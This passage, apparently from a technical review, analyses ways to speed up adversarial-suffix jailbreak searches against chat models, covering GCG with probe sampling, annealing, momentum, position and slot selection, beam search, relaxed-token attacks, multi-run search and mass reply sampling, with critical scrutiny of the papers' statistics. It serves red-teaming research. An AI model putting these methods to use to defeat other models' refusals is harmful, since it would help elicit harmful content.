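Prefix caching also affects comparisons by FLOPs. *Claudini* estimates FLOPs with a rule that multiplies by the total number of input and output tokens. Applied literally, the rule includes tokens whose keys and values are already cached, so caching would reduce a search's running time without lowering its FLOP count.

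## Probe sampling: screening candidates with a smaller model

GCG uses nearly all its compute to run the target model on candidates that it then discards. Prefix caching shortens each of those runs. Probe sampling avoids most of them by scoring every candidate with a much smaller language model, the draft model, and running the target model only on a selection. Zhao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) designed the method for GCG and then applied it to AutoPrompt, APE and AutoDAN.

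### How one step works

A small model's loss is a cheap but unreliable guide to a large model's loss. Probe sampling therefore measures at every step how well the two models agree, and the better they agree, the more candidates it drops on the draft model's evidence alone. After GCG has proposed its B candidates, the program takes five steps:

1. Compute the loss of all B candidates with the draft model.
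2. At the same time, draw k candidates at random (the probe set) and compute their loss with the target model.
3. Rank the probe set by each model's losses, and calculate an agreement score α from the two rankings.
4. Keep the (1 − α) × B/R candidates with the lowest draft losses, and always at least one. R is a fixed setting that shrinks this filtered set further.
5. Compute the target loss of the filtered set. The new suffix is the candidate with the lowest target loss in the probe set and the filtered set together.

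The agreement score is Spearman's rank correlation, a standard statistic for comparing two rankings. If dᵢ is the difference between candidate i's two ranks, the usual formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_k²) / [k × (k² − 1)]

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. Ranks are useful because two very different models can produce losses on very different scales.

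Suppose that the chosen reply is "Bonjour" and that the probe set contains five candidates with these invented losses:

| Candidate | Draft loss | Draft rank | Target loss | Target rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1 | 1 | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 5.4 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5.9 | 3 | 3.3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 6.2 | 4 | 2.6 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 6.8 | 5 | 2.9 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. With 512 candidates and R = 8, the program would keep 0.4 × 64 = 25.6 candidates, rounded down to 25.

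### 67 scorings instead of 512

By default, Zhao and colleagues use B = 512, a probe set of B/16 = 32 candidates, and R = 8. Their main draft model is GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and its average agreement with Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.45. At that level of agreement, the filtered set contains (1 − 0.45) × 512/8 ≈ 35 candidates. The target model scores these and the 32 in the probe set, for a total of 67 candidates per step, or 13% of the 512.

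The draft model still has to score all 512. If q is the cost of scoring a candidate with the draft model divided by the cost of scoring it with the target model, then the scoring work, as a share of what GCG needs, is

q + k/B + (1 − α)/R

GPT-2 has about 2% as many parameters as Llama 2 7B, so the share is roughly 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.15. Scoring 512 candidates with the draft model takes about as much compute as 10 forward passes of the target model. Scoring 67 candidates with the target model takes 67 passes, and GCG's gradient calculation takes the equivalent of 3. The total is 80 passes instead of 515, which should cut the FLOPs by a factor of 6.4.

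### Why speculative decoding would not work here

The idea of using a small model to reduce the work of a large one comes from speculative decoding, also called speculative sampling, which speeds up text generation. A small draft model generates several tokens ahead, and the large target model checks them all in one forward pass, which is faster than running a separate pass for each token.

The check preserves the target model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the draft model gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2, while the target model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The program always accepts "coffee" when the draft model proposes it, but accepts "tea" only 0.6/0.8 = 75% of the time and otherwise writes "coffee". "Tea" then appears with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the same as if the target model had been used alone.

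GCG's candidates are already complete when scoring starts, and the target model needs only one pass for each, so speculative decoding has no future tokens to guess. Probe sampling also uses a smaller model to reduce the target model's work, but unlike speculative decoding, it doesn't guarantee the same result as using the target model alone. If the draft model ranks the best candidate too low and it isn't in the probe set, the target model never scores it. Speculative decoding could still help other parts of a prompt search, such as generating the replies that AutoDAN checks for refusals.

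### Gains on Llama 2 and Vicuna

The main tests used the first 100 AdvBench requests and 100 exact strings, with 500 steps per search on one A100. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. Times and FLOPs are for one step of a search on a single request.

| Method | Seconds | FLOPs (trillions) | Success on single requests | Success on exact strings | One suffix, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
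| GCG | 9.2 | 202.3 | 69% | 57% | 84% |
| GCG with annealing | 2.7 | 50.6 | 68% | 55% | 88% |
| Probe sampling | 2.6 | 40.7 | 81% | 69% | 93% |
| Probe sampling with annealing | 1.6 | 32.3 | 74% | 64% | 91% |

Probe sampling alone makes a step 3.5 times faster and cuts its FLOPs by a factor of 5.0. A full search of 500 steps takes about 22 minutes instead of 77, and its success rate is no lower.

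The time falls less than the FLOPs because some of the work in each step remains however few candidates pass the filter. In a test with R = 64, the filtered set contained only about four candidates on average, yet a step still took 2.0 seconds. By Amdahl's law, shrinking the filtered set further could hardly raise the speed-up above 4.6. Zhao and colleagues also compiled the models with PyTorch's torch.compile, which removes some of the overhead of starting each calculation, but this cut the time per step only from 2.60 to 2.54 seconds.

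The gains on Vicuna 7B were smaller. A step on a single request took 2.3 seconds instead of 4.8, and the FLOPs fell by half, from 106.8 to 53.2 trillion. Half of GCG's FLOPs equals about 257 forward passes, but the default settings would need at most 173, even if the two models ranked the candidates in exactly opposite order. Zhao and colleagues may have used different settings for Vicuna, in which case the smaller speed-up is weak evidence of how well GPT-2 predicts Vicuna.

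Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, an independent implementation of GCG, offers probe sampling as an option, which made it up to 2.9 times as fast in its developers' tests. The paper's 3.5 is a better comparison than the 5.6 the developers use, because the 5.6 includes annealing, which isn't among *nanoGCG*'s listed options. *nanoGCG* also uses prefix caching by default, which makes plain GCG faster and may leave less time for probe sampling to save.

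### Simulated annealing as a companion

Simulated annealing is a search rule named after the slow cooling of metal. It always accepts a change that lowers the loss, and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability

exp(−Δ/T)

where T, the temperature, falls as the search goes on. A change that raises the loss by 0.5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at T = 1 but only a 0.7% chance at T = 0.1. The search can leave a dead end early on and settles down later.

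On single requests to Llama 2, annealing alone made GCG 3.4 times faster, nearly as much as probe sampling did, without needing a draft model. On Vicuna it was slightly faster than probe sampling. The annealed version used only a quarter of GCG's FLOPs per step, so it must have scored fewer candidates, perhaps by accepting one before testing all 512. The acceptance rule can't save time by itself, because the program has to compute a candidate's loss before applying the rule.

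The speed-ups from probe sampling and annealing would multiply to about 12 times if they were independent, but together they reached 5.6 times. Both reduce how often the target model scores candidates, so their savings overlap. Adding annealing to probe sampling cuts a step from 2.6 to 1.6 seconds, but success on single requests falls from 81% to 74%. With 100 requests, chance could explain that fall, but success on exact strings also fell, by five points.

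Annealing doesn't always improve GCG. Tan studied an annealed variant called T-GCG in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. In *Claudini*, its average loss was more than twice that of plain GCG at equal compute.

### AutoPrompt and the size of the draft model

Zhao and colleagues used RoBERTa-large as the target model for AutoPrompt, as in the original experiments, and RoBERTa-base as the draft model. For AutoDAN, they again used Llama 2 and GPT-2. The last column shows accuracy for AutoPrompt and attack success rate for AutoDAN.

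| Search | Seconds before | Seconds after | Speed-up | Result before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt, film reviews | 228.4 | 127.2 | 1.8× | 91.4% → 90.6% |
| AutoPrompt, sentence pairs | 42.7 | 23.6 | 1.8× | 69.3% → 68.9% |
| AutoDAN-GA | 424.2 | 182.7 | 2.3× | 56.2% → 55.9% |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 237.9 | 95.3 | 2.5× | 60.8% → 62.1% |

AutoPrompt gains least because its draft model is too large relative to its target model. The draft model, RoBERTa-base, has about 125 million parameters and the target, RoBERTa-large, has about 355 million, so q is roughly 0.35. Even if the target model scored no candidates, the speed-up could not exceed 1/0.35 ≈ 2.8. With the same k, R and α as in the default GCG case, the remaining share of the scoring work is 0.35 + 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.48, which gives a speed-up of 2.1, close to the measured 1.8.

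A smaller draft model would increase the maximum possible speedup, but it would have to fill blanks well enough to predict which trigger tokens help RoBERTa-large. The potential speedup was larger for GCG because Llama 2 is more than 50 times the size of the draft model, GPT-2.

The results before probe sampling match the ones that Shin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues published for AutoPrompt and AutoDAN. Seven of the eight GCG success rates on Llama 2 and Vicuna also match those of Zou and colleagues to the percentage point. The eighth, for single requests to Llama 2, is 69%, where Zou and colleagues reported 56%. Searches this variable would be unlikely to agree so closely if rerun, so Zhao and colleagues probably copied the earlier results. In that case, a change of a point or so could come from differences between the two implementations.

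### APE and AutoDAN have fewer candidates to sample

For APE, the target model was Vicuna 7B and the draft model was GPT-2. The search became 2.3 times faster on the word problems in GSM8K, 1.8 times on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, and 3.0 times on BBH, a set of especially hard tasks from BIG-Bench. Zhao and colleagues report the average of the three, a speed-up of 2.4 times.

These gains are below the 3.5 for GCG, and the formula for the scoring work suggests that small populations are the reason. APE proposes only about 50 candidates, so a sixteenth of them is about three. With three candidates, Spearman's correlation can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), which makes it weak evidence of agreement on the rest. With an AutoDAN population of 16, the probe set would contain one prompt, which can't be ranked. Small populations therefore need a larger fraction of their candidates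 in the probe set, which reduces the saving.

AutoDAN also has steps that screening doesn't speed up, such as rewriting prompts and generating replies to check for refusals. Screening also complicates selection more for AutoDAN than for GCG, which needs only the best candidate. AutoDAN draws parents from the whole population according to their fitness, but the prompts that the filter removed have no target loss from which to calculate it.

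GPT-2 may also be of little use to APE. It can solve hardly any GSM8K problems, so scoring instructions by the share of correct answers would give nearly all of them the same score. GPT-2 could still rank instructions by the probability it assigns to the correct answer, but an instruction that raises this probability may not help a model that can do the arithmetic.

### A 3 where Spearman's formula has a 6

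The equation for the agreement score in the paper is not quite Spearman's:

α = 1 − 3 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_k²) / [k × (k² − 1)]

With a 3 in place of the 6, α equals (1 + ρ)/2, so it ranges from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1. The "Bonjour" example would score 0.8 instead of 0.6, and the program would keep 12 candidates instead of 25. Unrelated rankings would score 0.5 on average. Zhao and colleagues describe a score of 0 as no agreement, but under their equation it means the two rankings are exactly opposite.

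This changes what the average score of 0.45 means. If it is Spearman's correlation, GPT-2 predicts Llama 2's ranking moderately well. If it comes from the printed equation, the correlation is 2 × 0.45 − 1 = −0.10, and GPT-2's ranking is slightly worse than a random one.

The code in the paper's appendix suggests that the experiments used the usual formula. It calls a function named `spearmanr`, the name of SciPy's standard routine, and subtracts the result from 1 without rescaling it. But the code is a sketch that would not run as printed, so it is weak evidence of what the experiments computed.

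The reported spread suggests the opposite. Zhao and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.1 for the score and take it as a sign that agreement really varies between candidate sets. But with only 32 candidates in the probe set, a true correlation of 0.45 would produce a standard deviation of about 0.15 from sampling error alone. The printed equation would give unrelated rankings an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.09, which is close to the reported figures. The spread would also be smaller if they first averaged the scores within each search, so it doesn't settle the question either.

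### The draft model that agreed least worked best

If agreement matters, a draft model that agrees better with the target should filter better. Zhao and colleagues tested seven draft models with Llama 2 as the target, using a separate validation set of 100 requests. Plain GCG succeeded on 66% of these requests and took 9.16 seconds per step.

| Draft model | Parameters | Agreement (α) | Success rate | Seconds per step |
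|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 0.45 | 85% | 2.60 |
| GPT-Neo | 125M | 0.51 | 81% | 2.82 |
| Flan-T5 | 248M | 0.61 | 57% | 3.89 |
| BART | 406M | 0.46 | 76% | 2.93 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 0.52 | 72% | 3.38 (two processors) |
| Phi | 1.3B | 0.52 | 82% | 4.83 (two processors) |
| Sheared-LLaMA | 1.3B | 0.35 | 91% | 3.93 (two processors) |

Of the seven models, Flan-T5 has the highest agreement but the lowest success rate, below even that of plain GCG, while Sheared-LLaMA has the lowest agreement and the highest success rate. Spearman's correlation between agreement and success across the seven models is about −0.8, whereas the method's rationale implies a positive correlation.

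Part of this follows from the design, since a higher α leaves fewer candidates for the target model. But the difference is small, with about 25 candidates in the filtered set at Flan-T5's score and about 42 at Sheared-LLaMA's. With GPT-2 as the draft model, doubling the filtered set by changing R from 8 to 4 didn't raise the success rate.

A better explanation may be that α measures agreement over the whole batch, while the search depends only on the best few candidates. A draft model could rank the mediocre candidates correctly and still miss the best one. This could explain why agreement doesn't predict success, but not why the relationship is so strongly negative.

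Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that Sheared-LLaMA did best because it is a pruned version of Llama 2, made by removing parts of the larger model, and that Flan-T5 did badly because it is very different from Llama 2. Both suggestions are plausible, but if they are right, Sheared-LLaMA should have had the highest agreement score and Flan-T5 one of the lowest. The numbers would make sense if the column listed 1 − α, but the paper describes them as agreement scores.

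Sheared-LLaMA's 91% also required a second A100, as did the other two draft models with more than a billion parameters. Counting both GPUs, a step with Sheared-LLaMA takes 7.9 seconds of processor time, only 14% less than with plain GCG. With Phi the total is 9.7 seconds, more than with plain GCG. Smaller draft models don't need the second GPU. GPT-2 adds little to the memory Llama 2 already uses, and Zhao and colleagues report that probe sampling with it fits in memory wherever plain GCG does.

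### Does measuring the agreement help?

The program could save itself the measurement by using the same α at every step. Zhao and colleagues tried four fixed values:

| α | Size of filtered set | Success rate | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 70% | 2.17 |
| 0.6 | 26 | 77% | 2.41 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 75% | 2.71 |
| 0.0 | 64 | 81% | 3.01 |
| Measured at each step | 35 on average | 85% | 2.60 |

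Measuring α gave the best result, but it beat always keeping 64 candidates by only four points on 100 requests, which could easily be chance. It beat the two fixed sizes closest to its own average by eight to ten points, which is still not clearly more than chance.

The evidence for the other design choices is similar. Success was 85% with Spearman's correlation, 79% with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, 74% with Kendall's tau and 70% with Pearson's correlation. The first three all compare rankings, and the choice between them affects the search only through how many candidates pass the filter. The 11-point gap between Spearman and Kendall is surprisingly large for such a small change, which suggests that the success rate varies a good deal from run to run.

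All these comparisons also use the same 85% for the default settings. Zhao and colleagues chose those settings because they did well on the validation set, so the 85% probably includes some luck. The 81% on the 100 test requests is a fairer estimate.

### Would random screening do as well?

The simplest alternative to probe sampling is to draw 67 of the 512 candidates at random, score them with the target model, and keep the best. This is the same as running GCG with a batch of 67. It needs no draft model and would take about 70 forward passes per step, compared with 80 for probe sampling. Zhao and colleagues didn't include this control in their ablations, so they haven't shown how much of the result depends on the draft model's ranking.

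Random screening is a fairly strong baseline. The best of m candidates drawn at random from N has an average rank of (N + 1)/(m + 1) among all N, which is 7.5 when 67 are drawn from 512. The search would therefore usually move to a suffix among the best few per cent of the batch. GCG already relies partly on random screening, because its batch of 512 is a random tenth of the swaps on its shortlists.

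The draft model could still improve the screening a lot. Random screening includes the best candidate 13% of the time. If the losses followed a normal distribution and the true rank correlation were 0.45, probe sampling would include it about half the time. If the correlation were close to zero, as the printed equation implies, both methods would include it equally often, and running GPT-2 would waste time.

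The benefit of finding the very best candidate depends on how much lower its loss is than that of the seventh or eighth best. If the gap is small, a search with random screening loses little per step, but if it is large, the search will need more steps. Only a test of probe sampling against random screening with the same compute can show which is true. *Claudini* compared probe sampling with plain GCG at equal FLOPs and found a slightly lower average loss for probe sampling, but that test didn't include random screening.

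### Does noise raise the success rate?

Success on single requests to Llama 2 rose from 69% to 81%, although skipping most of the candidates should make the search slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the draft model's errors help. GCG greedily takes the best candidate it has found, which can lead it into a dead end, and occasional random mistakes may lead it out. They compare this with stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, where noisy gradients from small batches of data often work better than exact ones from all the data.

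They see support for this in the tests of R:

| R | 64 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 70% | 85% | 81% | 76% | 79% |
| Seconds per step | 2.01 | 2.31 | 2.60 | 3.02 | 3.41 | 5.19 |

A lower R lets more candidates through, which makes the choice less noisy. Zhao and colleagues think R = 8 adds the right amount of noise, while 64 adds too much and 1 too little. The drop at R = 64 and R = 16 is clear enough, but the differences among the other four values are small for a sample of 100 requests.

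Annealing doesn't fit this explanation well. It deliberately adds randomness, yet it barely changed GCG's success rate, which went from 69% to 68% on single requests and from 57% to 55% on exact strings.

The strongest evidence against the noise explanation comes from the tests of the probe set's size:

| Size of probe set | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 64% | 72% | 85% | 86% | 85% | 87% |
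| Seconds per step | 2.10 | 2.57 | 2.60 | 3.41 | 5.61 | 9.58 |

With a probe set of 512, the target model scores every candidate, and the program picks the one with the lowest target loss. Plain GCG makes the same choice, and the draft model's errors can't affect it. The success rate should therefore be about the same as GCG's 66%, but it was 87%. The 21-point gap on 100 requests is too large to be chance.

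The success rate rose by more than noise can explain, most likely because the program used for probe sampling differs from the one used for the GCG baseline. This makes the run with all 512 candidates in the probe set the better baseline. Compared with that run, the default settings make each step 3.7 times faster and lower the success rate by only two points, which is well within chance.

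## Other ways to make one search cheaper

Probe sampling reduces the number of candidates the target model has to score. Other methods are meant to reduce different terms of the cost formula, T × (P + B × c) + V. Most of them keep GCG's loop but are designed to find a working suffix in fewer steps. A few replace the loop, and one searches among the model's replies instead of changing the prompt.

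### Averaging gradients over several steps

GCG computes a new gradient at every step and discards the old one. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, keep a running average. Their method, MAC (Momentum Accelerated GCG), combines the average g with each new gradient gₜ,

g ← μ × g + (1 − μ) × gₜ

and builds GCG's shortlists from g. Setting μ to 0 gives plain GCG. The averaging takes almost no compute, so MAC gets any reduction in steps nearly free.

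Momentum makes most sense when one suffix has to work on several requests and the program takes the requests in turn. Suppose token A would change the loss by an estimated +4 on the first request and −3 on the second, and token B by an estimated −1.5 on both. At the second request, GCG ranks A first. With μ = 0.6, A scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−3) = 1.2 and B scores −1.5, so MAC ranks B first. With a single request, the old gradients add less because they describe the same loss at earlier suffixes.

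The results fit this explanation. Zhang and Wei attacked 100 AdvBench requests separately, with at most 20 steps each, and repeated the experiment five times. On Vicuna 7B, GCG needed 12.62 steps on average, and MAC at its best setting needed 12.37, or 2% fewer. The average varied by about 0.3 steps from run to run. On Mistral 7B, MAC needed more steps than GCG at three of the four values of μ.

Zhang and Wei built one suffix on 20 requests and tested it on all 100. Success on Vicuna was 38.1% with GCG and 48.6% with MAC, but the standard deviation between runs was 9 points for GCG and 15 for MAC, so five runs are too few to tell whether the gain is real. The gain on Mistral was only three points, but it is better supported because the runs there varied by about two points. Zhang and Wei judged success by checking responses against a list of refusal phrases.

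### Correcting the gradient's estimate

A better shortlist would also save steps. In the earlier toy weather report, GCG's estimate wrongly ranked "sun" above "rain" because "sun" was further from the current word.

*Faster-GCG* (2024) adds a penalty for the distance between the embeddings of the old and new tokens. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead rank tokens by direction. They compute the cosine of the angle between each swap and the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and shortlist the tokens with the highest values. A cosine of 1 means the directions match exactly. They then draw at random from the shortlist, favouring tokens with a larger estimated fall in loss.

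The table applies both corrections to the toy model, with a penalty of 1 per unit of distance. It also adds a fourth word, "hail", with the embedding (5, 3).

| Swap for "fog" | Estimated change | Distance | Estimate with penalty | Cosine | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | −3.5 | 2.06 | −1.44 | 0.76 | +0.5 |
| rain | −3.0 | 1.41 | −1.59 | 0.95 | −2.0 |
| hail | −10.0 | 4.47 | −5.53 | 1.00 | +6.0 |

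Both corrections rank "rain" ahead of "sun", but they put "hail", the worst choice, first. A penalty of 3 would move "rain" back to the top, but ranking by direction can't, because "hail" lies in exactly the right direction but is too far away. The program still has to score the shortlisted tokens exactly.

With the same fixed attack budget, *Faster-GCG* reached lower losses than GCG and a success rate 3.7% higher on average. These gains can't be converted directly into a speed-up.

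Most of the steps that TAO-Attack saves come from changing the loss rather than from ranking by direction. Xu and colleagues compared it with I-GCG, a 2024 variant of GCG that swaps several tokens at once and uses different target replies. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the average number of steps fell from 604 to 305, and success rose from 68% to 92%. When they tested the parts separately, ranking by direction cut the steps only from 702 to 620. Changing the loss cut them to 261, and a further change cut them to 243.

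The ordinary target loss can be low even when the model agrees and then refuses. The new loss still rewards the chosen opening, but adds a penalty if the model is likely to follow it with a refusal. Once the model produces the opening, the program penalises whatever the model currently writes next, which pushes the search towards a different continuation.

The new loss also makes each step slower. Xu and colleagues measured 5.7 seconds per step for I-GCG and 6.1 to 7.1 for TAO-Attack, depending on which penalty is active. At those speeds, 604 steps of I-GCG take 57 minutes and 305 steps of TAO-Attack take 31 to 36, so TAO-Attack needs about half the steps but is only 1.6 to 1.9 times faster.

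### Choosing which positions to change

GCG treats all positions in the suffix alike. The gradient at each position has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, including the one already there. In *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) found that over 1,000 steps of GCG, the winning swap usually replaced a token whose own entry was positive.

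The MAGIC method changes only those positions. If j positions qualify, it changes √j of them at once in each candidate, so nine qualifying positions give three changes per candidate.

The sign of the current token's entry is a rough guide to which positions are worth changing, because GCG estimates the effect of a swap as the new token's entry minus the current token's entry. If the current token has an entry of 0.4 at one position and the best replacement has −0.2, the estimated change is −0.6. If the entries at another position are −0.1 and −1.0, the estimated change is −0.9. MAGIC would skip the second position because its current token's entry is negative, even though the estimated decrease is larger there. Ranking positions by the difference would need no extra passes through the model.

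Li and colleagues report that MAGIC achieves a speed-up of up to 1.5 times over GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat, measured in running time on the same hardware. On 50 AdvBench requests, MAGIC succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 54% for GCG. (The paper's introduction gives 80%, but the abstract and results table give 74%.) MAGIC scores as many candidates per step as GCG, so it must save time mainly by needing fewer steps.

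In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) question whether the altered tokens belong at the end of the request. A request of 14 tokens has 15 slots where new tokens could go: before the first token, between each adjacent pair, and after the last. For each of 50 AdvBench requests, they put five tokens into one slot at a time and ran 100 steps of GCG against Llama 2 7B Chat. The end was never the best slot, though it would have been the best for about three of the 50 requests if every request had 15 slots and all slots were equally good.

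Testing every slot this way would take more compute than it saves, so Jeong and colleagues use attention weights as a faster predictor. These are the numbers inside a model that determine how much one token draws on another. The program puts a probe token into every slot, runs the model once, and measures how much attention the probes receive from the fixed tokens that close the user's message, just before the reply. Slots with more attention get a larger share of the 20 tokens, and GCG then optimises the tokens as usual. The preparation takes about 200 milliseconds.

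| Target model | Steps to success, GCG | Steps to success, SlotGCG | Success, GCG | Success, SlotGCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 138.1 | 40.5 | 52% | 80% |
| Llama 2 13B | 141.8 | 38.0 | 58% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7 | 19.3 | 56% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.2 | 19.3 | 86% | 86% |
| Vicuna 7B | 22.9 | 23.6 | 80% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.9 | 30.8 | 68% | 68% |

The gains are large on the three Llama models and small or absent on the others, which GCG already broke within 30 steps. These step counts cover only successful searches, but SlotGCG also succeeded on more requests than GCG on Llama 2 7B. If failed searches are included and ran to the 500-step limit, GCG used about 600 steps per success on that model and SlotGCG about 166, a ratio of 3.6 compared with 3.4 for successful searches alone.

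Jeong and colleagues also used the slots with other attacks. They claim speed-ups of up to ten times, but the largest speed-up in their results is 6.4 times, for I-GCG on Llama 2 7B.

Spreading adversarial tokens through the request makes prefix caching less useful, because when a token near the start changes, the program has to process the rest of the request again. If the request, adversarial string and reply are 20 tokens each, the program processes up to 60 tokens per candidate instead of 40. At 60 tokens per candidate, a search with 3.4 times fewer steps would process only about 2.3 times fewer tokens.

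### Several swaps and fewer candidates

Like MAGIC, ACG (Accelerated Coordinate Gradient) changes several tokens per step. It also reduces the number of candidates as the search goes on, so it is meant to lower both T and B. The AI testing company Haize Labs announced ACG in 2024 as 38 times faster than GCG.

Swapping several tokens at once can save steps while many single swaps still help. If each shortlisted swap has a 50% chance of helping, and the swaps don't affect each other, three swaps all help 12.5% of the time. About 64 of 512 candidates would then combine three helpful swaps, and the best of them could make as much progress as three ordinary steps. Late in a search, perhaps only one swap in 50 still helps. All three swaps would then help in only one of 125,000 candidates, so the program does better with single swaps.

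This also suggests why the set of candidates can shrink. GCG's shortlists hold 5,120 single swaps, but three of them can be combined in billions of ways, so a search that moves from triple swaps to single ones has far fewer possibilities to sample. For example, a hypothetical schedule of 100 steps with 512 candidates, 100 with 256 and 300 with 128 would score 115,200 candidates, compared with GCG's 256,000.

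Such a schedule alone reduces the search's computation by a factor of only 2.2. Reaching a factor of 38 also requires far fewer steps, and the headline figure doesn't show how much each change contributes.

### Building the suffix without gradients

BEAST doesn't use gradients. Sadasivan and colleagues (2024) designed it to run within one minute on one graphics processor (*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*).

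The method writes the suffix from left to right with a beam search. It keeps several partial suffixes, samples continuations of each from the target model's next-token probabilities, and computes the target loss of every extended suffix. The suffixes with the lowest loss form the next beam. Because the tokens come from the model's predictions, the text reads more naturally than GCG's.

The search is faster because it scores fewer candidates, not because it removes the gradient, which takes only 0.6% of the compute in a GCG step. If the search keeps 15 partial suffixes, tries 15 continuations of each, and stops at 40 tokens, it needs 15 × 15 × 40 = 9,000 scorings. A standard GCG run needs 28 times as many. The search makes only one pass, so the user also knows the number of steps in advance.

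The drawback of beam search is that it can't revise earlier tokens. GCG can replace a bad third token at step 400, but in BEAST every surviving suffix may share that token by the time its effect becomes clear.

On Vicuna 7B, Sadasivan and colleagues report 89% success in under a minute per request, compared with 70% in more than an hour for GCG, a gradient-based attack. But Vicuna is an easy target, and GCG often breaks it long before finishing its usual 500 steps. The speedup would be much smaller if GCG were allowed to stop at its first success.

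### Softened prompts and the loss on rounding

Language models can process a mixture of tokens, such as 60% "fog" and 40% "sun", by averaging their embeddings. An attack can therefore treat the prompt as a set of adjustable token weights and improve it with ordinary gradient steps, as image attacks do. Each gradient step takes about as much compute as three forward passes and adjusts every position at once. One GCG step takes 515 forward passes, which is enough compute for about 170 gradient steps.

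The final prompt must consist of real tokens, though, and rounding the mixtures can undo the progress. In the toy weather report, with only "fog" and "sun" in the vocabulary, the loss is 4.0 for "fog" and 4.5 for "sun". A mixture of 56% "fog" and 44% "sun" has a loss of 3.23, lower than either word. Rounding it to the word with the larger share gives "fog" and brings the loss back to 4.0.

In a real suffix, the errors at 20 positions can add up, and the mixtures may depend on each other. This may be why two older relaxation methods, PEZ and GBDA, failed to produce a single exact string in the original GCG comparison. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, GBDA succeeded on 6% of requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 52% for GCG.

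Newer methods push the mixtures towards single tokens during the search. One is projected gradient descent (PGD), from *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler and colleagues, 2024). After each gradient step, PGD moves the weights to the nearest valid mixture, in which no weight is below zero and the weights add up to 1. It also limits how evenly the weights may be spread. Geisler and colleagues report that PGD is up to ten times faster than attacks on discrete tokens at reaching the same results.

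ADC (Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained optimisation), by Hu and colleagues (2024), starts with unrestricted mixtures of tokens and allows fewer and fewer tokens in each as the model predicts more of the target reply correctly. This gradual tightening spares the search the difficulty of choosing among separate tokens while it is far from its goal, and keeps rounding errors small at the end.

### Many short runs instead of one long one

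GCG uses all its steps on one suffix, so an unlucky early choice can limit every later step. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) divide the steps among several searches in *Breadth Beats Depth*. Their method, BOSS, runs GCG ten times for 30 steps each, picks four of the resulting suffixes, and continues each for 50 more steps. It then chooses the best of all 14 results. The total is 10 × 30 + 4 × 50 = 500 steps, the same as one standard run.

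Several short runs work better than one long run when success depends more on chance than on the length of the run. Suppose a 500-step run finds a good suffix half the time and a 30-step run finds one only 20% of the time. If the runs are independent, ten short runs take 300 steps in total and have an 89% chance of at least one success.

The program also has to select the best suffix from those it finds. Xiao and colleagues look for one suffix that works on 20 requests, and a suffix with a low average loss can still fail on some of them. They first keep only the suffixes that bring the loss below a threshold on nearly as many requests as the best one does. They then compare these by a weighted combination of the average loss and the loss on the hardest half of the requests.

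On Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7% over three runs. Using the new selection rule only to choose which suffixes to continue gave 55.0%, and using it only to choose the final suffix gave 65.2%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how the program chooses between suffixes, as well as how many it tries.

The reported saving in time is harder to explain. GCG took 471 minutes and BOSS 195, although both use 500 steps. Xiao and colleagues credit the division into short runs, but dividing the search doesn't by itself remove any scoring. With ten processors, the short runs could run in parallel and the user would wait for only 30 + 50 = 80 steps, but the total compute would stay the same. The paper mentions only one processor, an RTX 3090. It also appears unfinished, because the caption of its results for a second model describes the standard deviations as placeholders.

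### Sampling more replies to the same prompt

All the methods so far change the prompt. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, keep the request as it is and sample many replies. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that nearly always refuses may occasionally comply. If it complies with probability ρ, at least one of N independent replies complies with probability

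1 − (1 − ρ)^N

With ρ = 1%, this probability is 47% for 64 replies and more than 99.9% for 1,024. But generating 1,024 full replies takes a lot of compute, and most of them are near-identical refusals.

PDPS (Progressive Diverse Population Sampling) abandons most replies early. It starts 1,024 replies and generates 64 tokens of each. It keeps 256, generates another 64 tokens of each, then keeps 64 and completes them. At each cut, it looks for a set of replies that are fairly probable under the model and that differ from one another in meaning, as measured by the model's internal representations. No judge has to read the partial replies, because refusals resemble each other and a varied set can't contain many of them.

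For replies of 512 tokens, PDPS generates

1,024 × 64 + 256 × 64 + 64 × 384 = 106,496 tokens

which is 20% of the 524,288 that full sampling needs. For replies of 4,096 tokens, the share falls to 8%, because the short beginnings matter less. It can never fall below 64/1,024, or about 6%.

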